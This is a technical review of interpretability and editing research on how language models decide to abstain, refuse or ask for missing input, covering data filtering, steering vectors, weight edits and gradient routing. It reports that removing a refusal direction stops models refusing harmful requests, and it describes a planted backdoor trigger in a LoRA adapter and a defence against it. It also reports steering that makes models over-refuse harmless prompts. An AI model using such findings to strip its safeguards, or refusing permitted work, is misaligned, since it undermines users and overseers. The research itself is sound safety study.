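Rosser and Lee tested filtering in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026). They fine-tuned a partly trained OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples and studied seven traits, including political lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples by several methods, and removing the top 10% or 25% was generally no better than removing random ones, whichever method they used. Most of the traits even appeared in models trained only on coding problems. They suspect that fine-tuning elicits many of these traits from the earlier model instead of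 teaching them. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* also reports that filtering fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly.

Refusal was the exception, because it didn't increase after training on coding problems alone and filtering reduced it. Luo and colleagues had found little effect from deleting examples related to safety refusals, but they removed a much smaller share of the data and chose it differently.

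Rosser and Lee also planted 6,000 examples of risky financial advice among 6,000 harmless ones. Half the data then had to go, by one method or another:

| How the 6,000 removed examples were chosen | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Classifier on activations | 76.4% | 2.7% |
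| Language model reading each example | 97.3% | 0% |

Removing the right training examples can therefore eliminate a behaviour completely, even when removing those chosen by an influence function works little better than removing examples at random. The weakness in this case was the ranking. The definition of f may also matter. Paulo and colleagues compared misaligned with aligned answers to the same question, which cancels features that the answers share. Luo and colleagues used only the probability of abstaining replies, so general features of short, apologetic sentences could affect their ranking. A better measure for missing-input requests would be the log-probability of the request on the stripped prompt minus its log-probability on the complete one. A training example that made the model more likely to ask whether or not input was missing would raise both by similar amounts and score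 near zero.

### Can a researcher remove the behaviour through its examples?

Retraining without the examples a behaviour was traced to may not remove it. Deletion works when the behaviour depends on those examples, nothing else in the data teaches it, and the model didn't have it beforehand. The planted financial advice met all these conditions, but only a method that found nearly every risky example removed the misalignment completely. If 5% of a dataset is enough to teach a behaviour, a filter that misses a tenth of the relevant examples may have very little effect.

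Rosser's gradient atoms for missing input are active on at most 104 of the 5,000 training examples, so a deletion test would be easy to run. But changing those 5,000 examples cannot remove what Gemma learned in its earlier instruction tuning, so the first step is to measure how often it responds with a request for the missing text before the new fine-tuning. If it already does so on 80% of prompts with the input removed, and fine-tuning raises this to 90%, deletion should be expected to undo at most those 10 percentage points.

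A researcher could then retrain the model three times: once without the 104 examples, once without 104 random ones, and once without every example whose output asks for missing material. A text search and a quick read should find this last group. If only the third run lowers the hit rate, the atoms missed some of the relevant examples. If none does, the model's requests probably come from the earlier training or from general assistant behaviour. Rewriting the example outputs to invent results instead of asking for material couldn't replace the deletion test, because it would probably stop the model asking wherever the behaviour came from.

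## Activation measurements: where the model registers that it cannot answer

Retraining can show which examples a behaviour depends on, but not what the finished model does as it processes a prompt. Activations show this more directly, since a working gate must make them differ between a grammar prompt with its text missing and the same prompt with the text included. This difference is easy to record but harder to interpret, because it could reflect the missing text, the reply the model is about to write, or some unrelated difference between the prompts.

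### Directions made from averages

Most of this research uses steering vectors made from average activations. The researcher needs a set of prompts D⁺ on which the model should decline or ask, and a set D⁻ on which it should answer. If x is the activation at a chosen layer, usually at the last token before the reply, the vector is

r = (average of x over D⁺) − (average of x over D⁻)

Suppose the average activation is (3, 1) on stripped prompts and (1, 1) on complete ones. The difference r is (2, 0), and dividing it by its length gives r̂ = (1, 0). A new prompt with activation x gets the score x·r̂. A score near 3 suggests that the text is missing, and a score near 1 suggests that it is there.

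Good scores show that the information is present, but later layers may not use it, so researchers also change the activations while the model runs. Adding m r̂ to every activation x moves each one the same distance along the direction r̂. If the direction matters, a positive m should produce more of the behaviour and a negative m less. Researchers can also remove the direction by replacing x with x − (x·r̂)r̂. For example, if r̂ = (1, 0), then (3, 1) and (1, 1) both become (0, 1).

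The best-known result of this kind concerns safety refusals. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed r from harmful and harmless instructions in several chat models. Adding r made the models refuse harmless instructions, and removing it largely stopped them from refusing harmful ones. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) used the same calculation to detect questions that a model cannot answer from the information it has.

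In the 2024 experiment, the two sets of prompts differed in three ways, and r reflects all three. The harmful instructions met the condition for refusing, the models refused them, and the harmless instructions came from a different dataset.

### Pairs that differ in one phrase

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, addressed the dataset problem by building pairs of prompts with the same template for three reasons to abstain: ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm. To make a question ambiguous, they removed a detail, such as the year in "When did the 2006 film Casino Royale come out?", or replaced the subject with a name that several things share. For missing knowledge, they paired a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* with one about an invented novel. For harm, they paired a harmful instruction with a harmless one of the same form.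 They computed each direction from 64 pairs and tested it on 128 others, mainly in Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model with 36 layers.

Steering worked best in the middle layers. Subtracting a direction there lowered the hit rate for the corresponding kind of abstention in all three cases. Adding a direction raised the hit rate for ambiguity and missing knowledge, while the hit rate for harm was already 100%. But adding a direction also raised the false-alarm rate in all three cases, as expected from a constant shift. Random vectors of the same length produced no clear change in either rate, but this control was run only once.

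One steered reply looks a lot like a request for missing input. Asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, the model at first confidently answered 1940. With the ambiguity direction added, it noted in its reasoning that there were several pieces of legislation and asked the user to specify which bill. Subtracting the missing-knowledge direction had the reverse effect in another example, where the model gave an exact date for a game by a baseball team that doesn't exist.

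Itai and colleagues also computed directions from unmatched prompts, and these had consistently smaller effects at the same strength because they included differences in style between the two datasets. Suppose the reason for abstaining changes the average activation by (2, 0) and the difference in style changes it by (0, 4). Matched pairs have the same style on both sides, so subtracting one side from the other leaves (2, 0), whereas unmatched sets give (2, 4). After scaling (2, 4) to length 1, a push of 16 along it moves the activation by only about 7 in the useful direction and about 14 in the other. More prompts wouldn't help, because a consistent difference in style doesn't average out.

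The comparison somewhat favours the matched directions because the test prompts were constructed in the same way. A fairer test would use questions that people had actually asked. The lesson still applies to missing inputs, where matched pairs are unusually easy to make by deleting the text.

The three directions overlapped slightly. At the layers where steering worked best, the cosine similarity was 0.190 between missing knowledge and harm, 0.163 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.092 between ambiguity and harm. Random directions in this model typically have an absolute cosine similarity of only about 0.02. Steering by 16 along the missing-knowledge direction also moves the activations by about 3 along the harm direction, which may be enough to matter.

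Steering along one direction also affected other kinds of abstention, but unevenly. The missing-knowledge and harm directions each changed both of the other behaviours. The ambiguity direction changed abstention on questions about invented things but not refusals of harmful requests. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't explain this asymmetry. A likelier explanation is that refusals of harmful requests are harder to change, so a small amount of steering can change the response to a borderline question but not reverse a refusal.

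Itai and colleagues also measured how far apart the two sets of activations were, relative to the spread within each set. This ratio peaked in the middle layers at 2.65 for harm and 1.15 for missing knowledge, but did not rise notably for ambiguity. The ambiguity direction could steer the model even though the activations for ambiguous and clear questions overlapped heavily.

The model may still have detected the ambiguity, because the ratio ignores how the questions are paired. If three ambiguous questions score 1, 5 and 9 and their clear twins score 0, 4 and 8, the two sets overlap almost completely, yet every ambiguous question scores 1 more than its twin. A study of missing inputs should report the difference within each pair as well as the separation between the sets.

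### One direction for three kinds of unanswerable question

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, looked for a direction that different kinds of abstention share. They used about 500 questions from each of three benchmarks and computed one direction per benchmark in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The unanswerable questions were reading-comprehension questions whose passage lacks the answer, maths problems with no solution, and questions that rest on a false premise.

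Within each model, the three directions had cosine similarities between 0.24 and 0.57. Lim and colleagues used singular value decomposition to find the single direction that best represents all three. If every pair of directions has cosine similarity c, this direction captures (1 + 2c)/3 of their total squared length, which is a third when c is 0 and 60% when c is 0.4. The measured share was 55% to 67%, so the directions overlap substantially, but a large part of each is specific to its benchmark.

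To test the shared direction, they added it on answerable questions that the model had answered and subtracted it on unanswerable questions where the model had abstained. Without steering, the abstention rates on these two groups are therefore 0% and 100%. The table also includes a later test on short conversational openers, such as greetings, which give a model no reason to abstain.

| Model | Answerable, direction added | Answerable, random vector | Unanswerable, direction subtracted | Unanswerable, random vector | Openers, no steering | Openers, direction added |
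|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 3% | 10% | 64% | 14% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88% | 4% | 22% | 80% | 8% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 9% | 19% | 58% | 8% | 86% |

The direction also raised abstention from zero to between 88% and 93% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions not used to construct the direction. The suppression results are harder to interpret because a random vector also lowered abstention, by 20 to 42 percentage points. Abstaining therefore seems easier to disrupt than answering, and some of the suppression probably comes from disturbing the model in general. Lim and colleagues tried only one random vector per model, so it is hard to say how much.

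The judge counted a reply as abstaining if it rejected the question's premise, even if it then gave an answer, so "abstention" covers different kinds of reply. Most steered replies from Llama and Gemma gave no answer at all, but Qwen fully abstained on only 28% of the questions. It partly abstained on another 60%, nearly always by rejecting the premise.

### The condition or the reply?

The most revealing part of the experiment used 50 conversational openers. Llama normally answered "Hey man, what's up?" with a friendly remark. With the direction added, it objected that there was no earlier conversation or context, although the user had set no task and no information was missing. Lim and colleagues conclude that the direction may capture a broad tendency to withhold a response. The sample was small, and 13 of Qwen's replies were too garbled to count. But Qwen abstained in 32 of the remaining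 37, so its 64% abstention rate across all 50 if anything understates the effect.

Another possible explanation is that the direction represents "something is missing", and adding it makes the model act as if that were true. Complaining about missing context would then be the model's normal response to a false signal.

Suppressing the abstention direction also weakened all three models' refusal of harmful requests, although Lim and colleagues had computed it entirely from harmless questions. Harmful requests usually aren't missing any information, so if the direction only recorded missing information, suppressing it should have made little difference there. Together with the openers, this suggests that the direction probably represents the response ("don't answer") more than the condition ("a fact is missing").

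Comparisons that include the model's mistakes separate the condition from the reply more cleanly. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) did this for safety refusals in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. The usual refusal direction comes from comparing harmful prompts that the model refused with harmless prompts that it answered, so the condition and the reply change together. Joad and colleagues computed a second direction from harmless prompts alone, comparing those that the model wrongly refused with those that it answered, so that only the reply changes.

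The cosine similarity between these two directions was only about 0.1. It should have been much higher if the usual safety direction mainly represented the act of refusing. That direction therefore seems to contain a lot of information about harmfulness, even though adding it produces refusals. The exact figure may not mean much, because there were few wrongly refused prompts and the direction made from them was less stable than the others.

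The same comparison would be simple for the grammar prompt. A researcher would sort stripped prompts by whether the model asked for the missing text or invented it, and complete prompts by whether the model corrected the text or asked for it unnecessarily. Comparing stripped and complete prompts where the model asked for the text would isolate the effect of the missing text. Comparing stripped prompts where the model asked with those where it invented text would come closer to isolating the response, although the model's mistakes probably cluster on certain kinds of prompt.

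Joad and colleagues also studied incomplete requests as one of eleven categories of refusal. They steered Gemma 2 9B along each category's direction while it answered a question about stealing or the question "Why did you hit me?" Steering along the incomplete-request direction made it say that it didn't understand and add, "Please provide me with more context." The other directions produced different excuses, such as lacking a body or being unable to help with something illegal. When steered along the incomplete-request direction on a larger set of harmful prompts, Gemma treated the prompt as unclear in 76% of its refusals. The share was 60% in Llama 3 8B, but most of the steered replies from an older Qwen model weren't refusals.

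As with the openers, adding this direction produces the missing-input request whether or not anything is missing. At high strength, Gemma declined 92% of the prompts it should have declined and 94% of the harmless ones.

They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into individual features. Many features appeared in all eleven categories, and fewer were specific to particular topics or styles. Some of this overlap may come from the design, since nearly all the categories used the same harmless prompts for comparison. Any feature that is unusually inactive on those prompts would look like a refusal feature in every category that used them.

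An AI model labelled one feature "Missing-input/external-content requests", based on the prompts that activated it most strongly across all the data. When the prompts were only about crime, the label for the same feature was "Malware and doxxing requests", and when they were only requests for unsupported abilities, the label was about translating or transcribing attached media. The first label fits requests that refer to a missing attachment, but it doesn't fit requests for malware. Researchers should test a feature on matched pairs before trusting a promising label like this one.

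Removing a direction may also fail for reasons largely unrelated to its importance. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found that refusal features are redundant, with some becoming active only after others are suppressed.

### How much do abstention and safety refusal share?

The measured similarity between directions for missing knowledge or abstention and directions for harm or safety refusal varies widely across studies. Itai and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.190 between the directions for missing knowledge and harm. Lim and colleagues found between 0.25 and 0.68, depending on the model, for their shared abstention direction and a safety-refusal direction. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found between 0.70 and 0.79.

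Son and colleagues built 213 groups of four prompts on the same topic. In each group, one prompt asks about something that doesn't exist or that the model can't know, one makes a comparable request that the model should refuse on safety grounds, and the other two are answerable versions of the first two. Son and colleagues kept only groups on which all six of their models refused and answered as intended.

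That selection may explain much of the gap. In every group, both differences include a full change from answering to refusing, so any signal for the reply is at its strongest in both. Itai and colleagues kept questions regardless of how the model responded, which would dilute the signal. Son and colleagues also reported the layer where the two directions agreed most, while Itai and colleagues used the layers where steering worked best. The models differed too. These figures aren't fixed properties of language models, so cosine similarities from different designs can't be compared directly.

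Son and colleagues also report that each direction, scaled to length 1, has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line halfway between the two. This follows from the cosine similarity, so it is not further evidence of a large common part. If two directions have cosine similarity c, the component is √((1 + c)/2), which gives 0.92 for 0.70 and 0.95 for 0.79.

In Son and colleagues' transfer test, a classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also separated knowledge refusals from answerable questions with 80% to 86% accuracy. In the other direction, accuracy was only 58% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The signals specific to each type of refusal became distinct mainly in the last layers. There, the direction common to both types favoured words like "sorry", while the difference between the types separated words about availability from words like "legal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues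 suggest that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

The steered replies in Lim and colleagues' experiment fit this description. Under the abstention direction, 87% to 96% of the valid replies mentioned missing information, uncertainty or a false premise. Under the safety direction, the sorting program classed 96% to 100% as safety refusals, although it also put neutral phrases like "cannot answer" in that category.

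If the model's requests for missing input work the same way, removing the early, shared part would affect every kind of refusal. To change only those requests, an edit would need to act on what distinguishes them, perhaps in the late layers. But neither study included prompts like the stripped grammar prompt, and asking for a text is arguably a step towards helping rather than a refusal.

### Registering the gap and answering anyway

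A model that invents missing information may still have detected that it was missing. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found evidence of this in five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They gave the models maths problems with faults such as a deleted fact, and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem didn't give enough information. The models did so on only 17% to 54% of the faulty problems. Otherwise they usually made up what was missing or kept reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

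Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed attempts at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts that had run out of tokens, the model could abstain correctly at one of these points. When the researchers asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models often gave the right reason. But that question tells the model that something is wrong with the problem, which may be the only reason it notices a missing fact. Asking the same question about answerable problems would show how often the models invent a fault.

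The activation measurements avoid this difficulty. Liu and colleagues trained a linear classifier, or probe, on activations from 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. Its accuracy rose as the models reasoned and exceeded 80% for most of them by the end.

Overall accuracy could hide poor performance on the failures, which are the cases that matter here. For a rough calculation, suppose half the problems are unanswerable, the probe is 80% accurate, and the model abstains on 17% of the unanswerable ones. The failures then make up about 41% of all the problems. Even if all the probe's mistakes were on failures, it would detect about half of them. The model's activations would therefore contain the information that the problem was unanswerable in many cases where the model answered anyway.

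Late in the reasoning, however, the probe may partly be detecting doubts that the model has already written down. For the missing-input request, the measurement at the last token of the prompt is more interesting because the model has not written anything yet.

Liu and colleagues also used the signal to change behaviour. Their method probes the activations while the model reasons and encourages abstention only when they indicate that the problem is unanswerable, unlike adding a constant direction on every prompt. In the weakest model, this raised abstention on faulty problems from 17% to 61%, while accuracy on answerable problems fell only from 62.0% to 60.9%. This suggests that the models already had a usable signal that a problem was unanswerable, but that it influenced their replies too weakly.

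Declining could instead be the default. Itai and colleagues describe how *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traced part of this process for questions about people and things. The model studied there tends to refuse by default, and features that respond to familiar names suppress this tendency. If those features activate by mistake, the model makes up an answer. Intervening on the features could produce both refusals and invented answers.

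Requests for missing text could also be a default of this kind, and an average difference can't distinguish such a default from a detector of missing text. For example, r is 2 if a component has the value 2 on stripped prompts and 0 on complete ones, but also if it has the value 0 on stripped prompts and −2 on complete ones. In the second case, the component is inactive when the text is missing and responds when it is present. Measuring the component on unrelated prompts would give a baseline for telling the two cases apart.

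### What fine-tuning contributed

All of these measurements describe finished models, so they cannot show whether fine-tuning created a direction that controls abstention or only connected an existing direction to a reply. The constant vectors that some adapters learn show that the second is possible, since the original weights can supply the condition.

Son and colleagues took three instruction-tuned models and trained a second version of each on knowledge refusals and then safety refusals. The cosine similarity between the two refusal directions hardly changed, falling from 0.79 to 0.75 in Llama and Qwen and from 0.71 to 0.70 in Gemma, so their common structure did not depend on the extra training. But the comparison can't show how the directions first arose, because the original models had already had instruction tuning and the study used only prompts that they already refused correctly.

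Lim and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on three models that different developers had trained from the same Llama 3.1 base. The cosine similarity between abstention and safety refusal was 0.25, 0.26 and 0.32. The values could be similar because the models share a base, or because most post-training teaches much the same behaviour.

Joad and colleagues cite earlier work on safety refusals, which found that base models already refuse a substantial share of harmful requests and that refusal directions from instruction-tuned models also work in them. In those cases, fine-tuning seems to have strengthened something already there. The directions transferred less cleanly to the base version of an older Llama model, which often refused by claiming not to understand. Recent pre-training data can also include chatbot conversations and instruction examples, so a base model may have been trained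 on many refusals before fine-tuning.

No equivalent comparison seems to exist for missing inputs, but one is worth running because untuned Llama-2 models recognise incomplete tasks better than tuned ones. A researcher could compute the direction from stripped and complete grammar prompts in a base model and in its fine-tuned version. If the base model doesn't separate the two kinds of prompt at any layer, fine-tuning probably built the detector. If it separates them and pushing its activations along the direction produces a request for the text, fine-tuning probably made an existing behaviour more common. If it separates them but pushing never produces a request, fine-tuning most likely connected an existing detector to a new reply. This last inference holds only if the researcher has checked that the base model can write such a request in that format.

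## Weight edits and the controls they need

A weight edit changes a model permanently, whereas a steering vector works only while a program adds it to the activations. Weight edits can also help test where a behaviour is localised. If changing a few weights stops a model from asking for missing text, that is evidence that the behaviour depends on those weights, but the evidence is weaker if an equally careful edit elsewhere would also have worked.

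### Turning a steering vector into an edit

In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) start with a steering vector v for each layer. It is the average output of the layer's attention or MLP block on responses that show a behaviour, minus the average on responses that don't. They then edit individual attention heads and MLP neurons. If W is the matrix through which such a component writes its output, the edit is

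ΔW = λukᵀ

This has the same form as a rank-1 adapter, where k is the detector, u is the response and λ sets the size. The method needs no training, because k, u and λ each come from a formula.

The edit must change the component's output only along v, which determines the output direction u. On an input h, the edit adds λu(k·h) to the output. This is always a multiple of u, so u must lie along v.

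The input direction k should make the edit act most strongly on inputs where the component already writes along v. On input h, the component's output along v is v·(Wh) = (Wᵀv)·h, and the edit changes this by an amount proportional to k·h. Choosing k = Wᵀv makes the change proportional to the original output, so the two correlate perfectly across inputs. Sun and colleagues then scale u and k to length 1.

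The size λ depends on an importance score g, the cosine similarity between v and the component's output on its average input. For each component, they choose the λ that maximises

gλ − ρ[α|λ| + ½(1 − α)λ²]

The first term increases when components that write along v are strengthened and those that write against it are weakened. The penalty, with settings ρ and α, keeps the edits few and small. For positive λ, the slope is g − ρα − ρ(1 − α)λ. When g is greater than ρα, the best λ is where this slope is zero, at λ = (g − ρα)/[ρ(1 − α)]. If |g| is at most ρα, the best λ is zero. Reversing the sign of g reverses the sign of the best λ. With ρ = 0.4 and α = 0.5, a component with g = 0.5 gets λ = 1.5, and one with g = 0.1 gets λ = 0, so it is not edited.

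With these choices of u and k, the edit multiplies the component's output along v by a constant, 1 + λ/‖Wᵀv̂‖, where v̂ is v scaled to length 1. If an attention head writes 2 units along v when the text is missing and 0.1 when it is present, a factor of 1.2 gives 2.4 and 0.12. The edit therefore changes the strength of the head's response but not its gate. It can still alter the model's overall gate by strengthening some heads more than others.

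But the importance score depends on a head's average output along v, not on how well its gate separates the prompts. If stripped and complete prompts are equally common, a head that writes +2 along v on stripped prompts and −2 on complete ones has an average output of zero, so it gets no edit even though it separates them perfectly. A head that writes +1 on every prompt has no gate but can get a large edit.

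Sun and colleagues measured something close to both rates for safety refusals in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The unedited model refused the harmful prompts less often than the borderline harmless ones, possibly because the harmful prompts included text designed to get past its refusals.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Borderline harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 49.9% | 60.1% |
| Steering vector, strength 0.5 | 60.5% | 65.8% |
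| Steering vector, strength 1.5 | 80.1% | 76.0% |
| Steer2Edit | 88.1% | 66.4% |

The weight edit produced far more correct refusals than the steering vector at about the same false-alarm rate, so it did more than make the model more likely to refuse in general. However, average accuracy on maths, programming and common-sense questions fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. In the 70-billion-parameter version, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 66.6% to 97.0% and accuracy fell from 51.8% to 35.7%. A vision-language model lost almost no accuracy, so the loss varies a lot between models.

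### Protecting other behaviours

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) protects the model's existing capabilities during the edit itself. The method needs an edit set with the new replies and a capability set with examples of what the model should keep doing. It lowers the loss on the edit set while keeping the model's behaviour on the capability set nearly constant.

If the weights θ₀ are at a minimum of the capability loss, the slope is zero, so there is no linear term and a small change Δ raises the loss by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the curvature matrix. Most of the curvature usually lies in a few directions, so the method removes the components of each gradient step along those directions and keeps the rest.

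Real models are rarely at a minimum, so Ikram and colleagues measure the change with a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the part of the loss change that is linear in the model's output. The remainder is again quadratic in Δ, and its curvature matrix is well behaved in partly trained models. They approximate this matrix with K-FAC. Once they have computed the approximation, they can reuse it, and 3,000 edits take six minutes on one GPU.

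The two-weight example used for task vectors shows how this projection could affect the grammar prompt. The preference for asking over correcting has the gradient (2, 1) on the stripped prompt and (1, 1) on the complete one. Moving the weights by (−2, −1) lowers the preference by 5 on the stripped prompt, but also by 3 on the complete one. If the capability set contains the complete prompt, the protected direction is (1, 1). Removing it from (−2, −1) leaves (−0.5, 0.5), which lowers the preference by 0.5 on the stripped prompt and does not change it on the complete one. This is the separable direction, which nothing in ordinary training favoured.

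The two datasets determine whether CrispEdit acts on the gate or the response. If the new reply to a stripped prompt is an invented correction, the edit could shut the gate or attach a different response to it, and the loss would be the same either way. CrispEdit also protects only what the capability set covers, so a set of maths and general-knowledge questions would not specifically protect abstention or questions about ambiguous requests.

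The method reduced capabilities by less than 1% on average in tests on standard editing benchmarks. Ikram and colleagues leave the removal of harmful outputs to future work, so the method has no published result on a behaviour like the missing-input request. They also warn that many editing methods look successful only when the test supplies the beginning of the correct answer. An edit that lowers the probability of "Please provide the input" should therefore also be tested by having the model write its whole reply itself.

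An older method, AlphaEdit, uses a stricter constraint, which requires the edited matrix to give exactly the same output as before on every activation from the capability set. This guarantees the same behaviour on the set, but it rules out edits that change the activations harmlessly. When Sun and colleagues adapted AlphaEdit to safety refusals, the refusal rate rose only from 49.9% to 50.3%. They blame the constraint, but they also edited just one MLP layer, which could explain the failure by itself.

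An edit can also protect a specific related behaviour. *Safe Downstream Adaptation of LLMs via Refusal-Orthogonal Gated Editing* estimates the activation directions for safety refusal and keeps all task training orthogonal to them. In Llama-3.1-8B, harmful attacks succeeded less often with this method than after standard fine-tuning. When the target is the missing-input request, it might be worth protecting abstention directions in the same way, since the two behaviours may share much of their mechanism.

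### Overriding a gate, and writing a new one

In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) deal with a planted gate whose trigger the defender doesn't know. They trained LoRA adapters on grade-school maths with 5% poisoned examples, so that the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. The defender has the original model, the suspect adapter, and some harmful and harmless prompts without the trigger.

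Despite its name, LoRA-Patch changes activations and leaves all weights, including the adapter's, as they were. It computes the usual refusal direction as a unit vector in the original model (b) and in the adapted model (c). It then takes the part of c perpendicular to b and scales it to length 1 to get o. While the model runs, the patch adds 1.1b + 0.6o to the activations in each of the last eight layers.

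Across three models and five kinds of trigger, the average attack success rate fell from 74–78% to 39–50%, and maths accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points. Stronger patches suppress the trigger further but reduce maths accuracy more. In one test on Llama-3-8B, the default strength lowered attack success from 72% to 22%, with maths accuracy at 72%. The strongest setting lowered attack success to 10%, with maths accuracy at 66%.

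The patch changes only the response, pushing it towards refusal on every prompt, with or without the trigger. The planted gate still works, so the behaviour returns in full when someone removes the patch. Maths problems are also an easy control, because a slight push towards refusal is unlikely to make a model refuse them. Harmless questions that resemble harmful ones would be a harder test of the false-alarm rate.

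A low attack success rate is not enough to show that a patch worked, because the patch may have broken the model. Patching the middle layers reduced attack success to zero, but maths accuracy also fell to zero. Patching the early layers also destroyed maths accuracy, yet attack success rose to 100%. A model that can't do any maths is unlikely to carry out attacks perfectly, so the scoring probably counted broken replies as successes. Using a phrase search to count requests for missing text could cause similar errors.

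An edit can also add a complete gate. In *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues let an AI agent edit the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to bring its answers to differential equations closer to the reference answers. The model tended to leave out certain braces in its mathematical notation. In one run, the agent built a gate by training a linear detector on 85 last-layer neurons to recognise when the model was about to choose whether to write a brace, with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. To add the response, it changed the neurons' output weights in proportion to the detector's coefficients, so that together they pushed towards the brace at those points. The same design could probably teach a model to ask for missing text, provided its activations already distinguish stripped prompts from complete ones.

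### Containing a behaviour during training

A researcher can decide in advance where in a model a behaviour will go, instead of searching for it after training. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) use masks to control which parts of a network each training example can update. The masks change only the gradients, so the whole network still processes every example.

To remove a subject from a small language model, researchers added extra neurons and trained the model from scratch on children's stories. A fifth of the stories mentioned forests or trees. On selected tokens in those stories, they sent most of the learning to the extra neurons. After training, they deleted these neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on the other stories to repair the damage. When only some of the forest stories had labels, this method removed the subject better than training without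 the labelled stories.

The method can capture more than the labelled examples, which Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In another model, they confined learning about the token "California" to one entry of the activations in a range of layers. After training, that entry was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not routed those words. For missing-input requests, absorption could help if routing the grammar examples also captured requests for text to translate, but it could be a problem if routing them captured abstention too.

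*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) develops the idea by masking the gradients of the weights themselves instead of the gradients that flow through activations. This disturbs the rest of training less and lets less of the unwanted material leak into other weights. On ordinary examples, the method also sets the designated weights to zero while the model runs, so the model learns to work without them before they are permanently deleted.

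Routing makes localisation true by construction, so it provides no evidence about where ordinary fine-tuning would have put the behaviour. It also can't confine what a model learned earlier. For example, a model that already asks for missing text would still have that behaviour in its old weights after the deletion.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, use a method called GRASP to try to limit side effects such as emergent misalignment without labelling any examples. They assume that the side effect pushes the weights in the same direction on every example, while a varied task pushes them in many directions. The largest term in the singular value decomposition of the weight update should then correspond to the side effect.

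GRASP fine-tunes the model once in the ordinary way and finds the largest term's output direction u and input direction v for each adapted matrix. It then discards the result and trains again from the start. At every step, it replaces the gradient g of each matrix with

g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ

where ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. This stops training from changing how strongly inputs along v produce outputs along u, but keeps whatever connection the original model had. GRASP therefore acts on a pairing of detector and response. Other input directions can still lead to the same output.

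A theorem gives conditions under which GRASP finds the right pair. If u_S and v_S are the true directions of the side effect, then

|u·u_S| |v·v_S| ≥ 1 − 2m/(s√r) − (a noise term)

Here s is the average size of the side effect's push, m is the size of the task's average push, and r is the number of directions over which the task spreads. The noise term shrinks as the dataset grows. If s is five times m and r is 25, the second term is 2/(5 × 5), or 0.08, so the product is at least 0.92 before accounting for noise. A second theorem limits the share of the task's push that the projection removes to the order of 1/√r.

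| Fine-tuning data | Side effect, ordinary | Side effect, GRASP | Task score, ordinary | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, 32-billion-weight model | 59.1% misaligned | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice, 1.5-billion-weight model | 2.5% misaligned | 0.6% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Right-leaning financial advice, 1.5-billion-weight model | 47.3% right-leaning | 39.7% | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

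The task scores measure how often the model writes insecure code, how closely it follows the style of the bad medical advice, and how substantive its financial advice is. The misalignment questions cover unrelated subjects, so the first two rows in effect show fewer false alarms with about the same hit rate.

The drop on insecure code is smaller than it looks because the 59.1% includes incoherent replies. Without them, misalignment fell from 4.0% to zero. On medical advice, misaligned answers fell from roughly 20 in 800 to 5. For the financial data, 33.6% of the model's political answers were right-leaning before any fine-tuning, so GRASP removed a little over half of the drift. The model's financial advice improved only compared with ordinary fine-tuning, since the original model had scored 1.69.

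GRASP would probably not isolate missing-input requests in a dataset like Alpaca, because the largest direction there is more likely to reflect something common to most examples, such as the style of the answers.

### Why a successful edit is weak evidence of location

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the seemingly natural assumption that a behaviour should be edited where the model stores it, and that a successful edit confirms the location. The test used 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model, could reproduce.

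They used causal tracing to locate each fact. The model originally gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle. Adding noise to the "Space Needle" tokens reduced this to 0.001. They then copied the original activations from a few neighbouring layers into the noisy run. The more the probability recovered, the more information about the fact those layers seemed to carry.

They then used ROME, which makes a rank-1 update to one MLP matrix, to make the model give a false answer. If a fact's location mattered for editing, the edits should have worked best in the layers with the strongest tracing effects. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing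 effect raised this to 94.8%.

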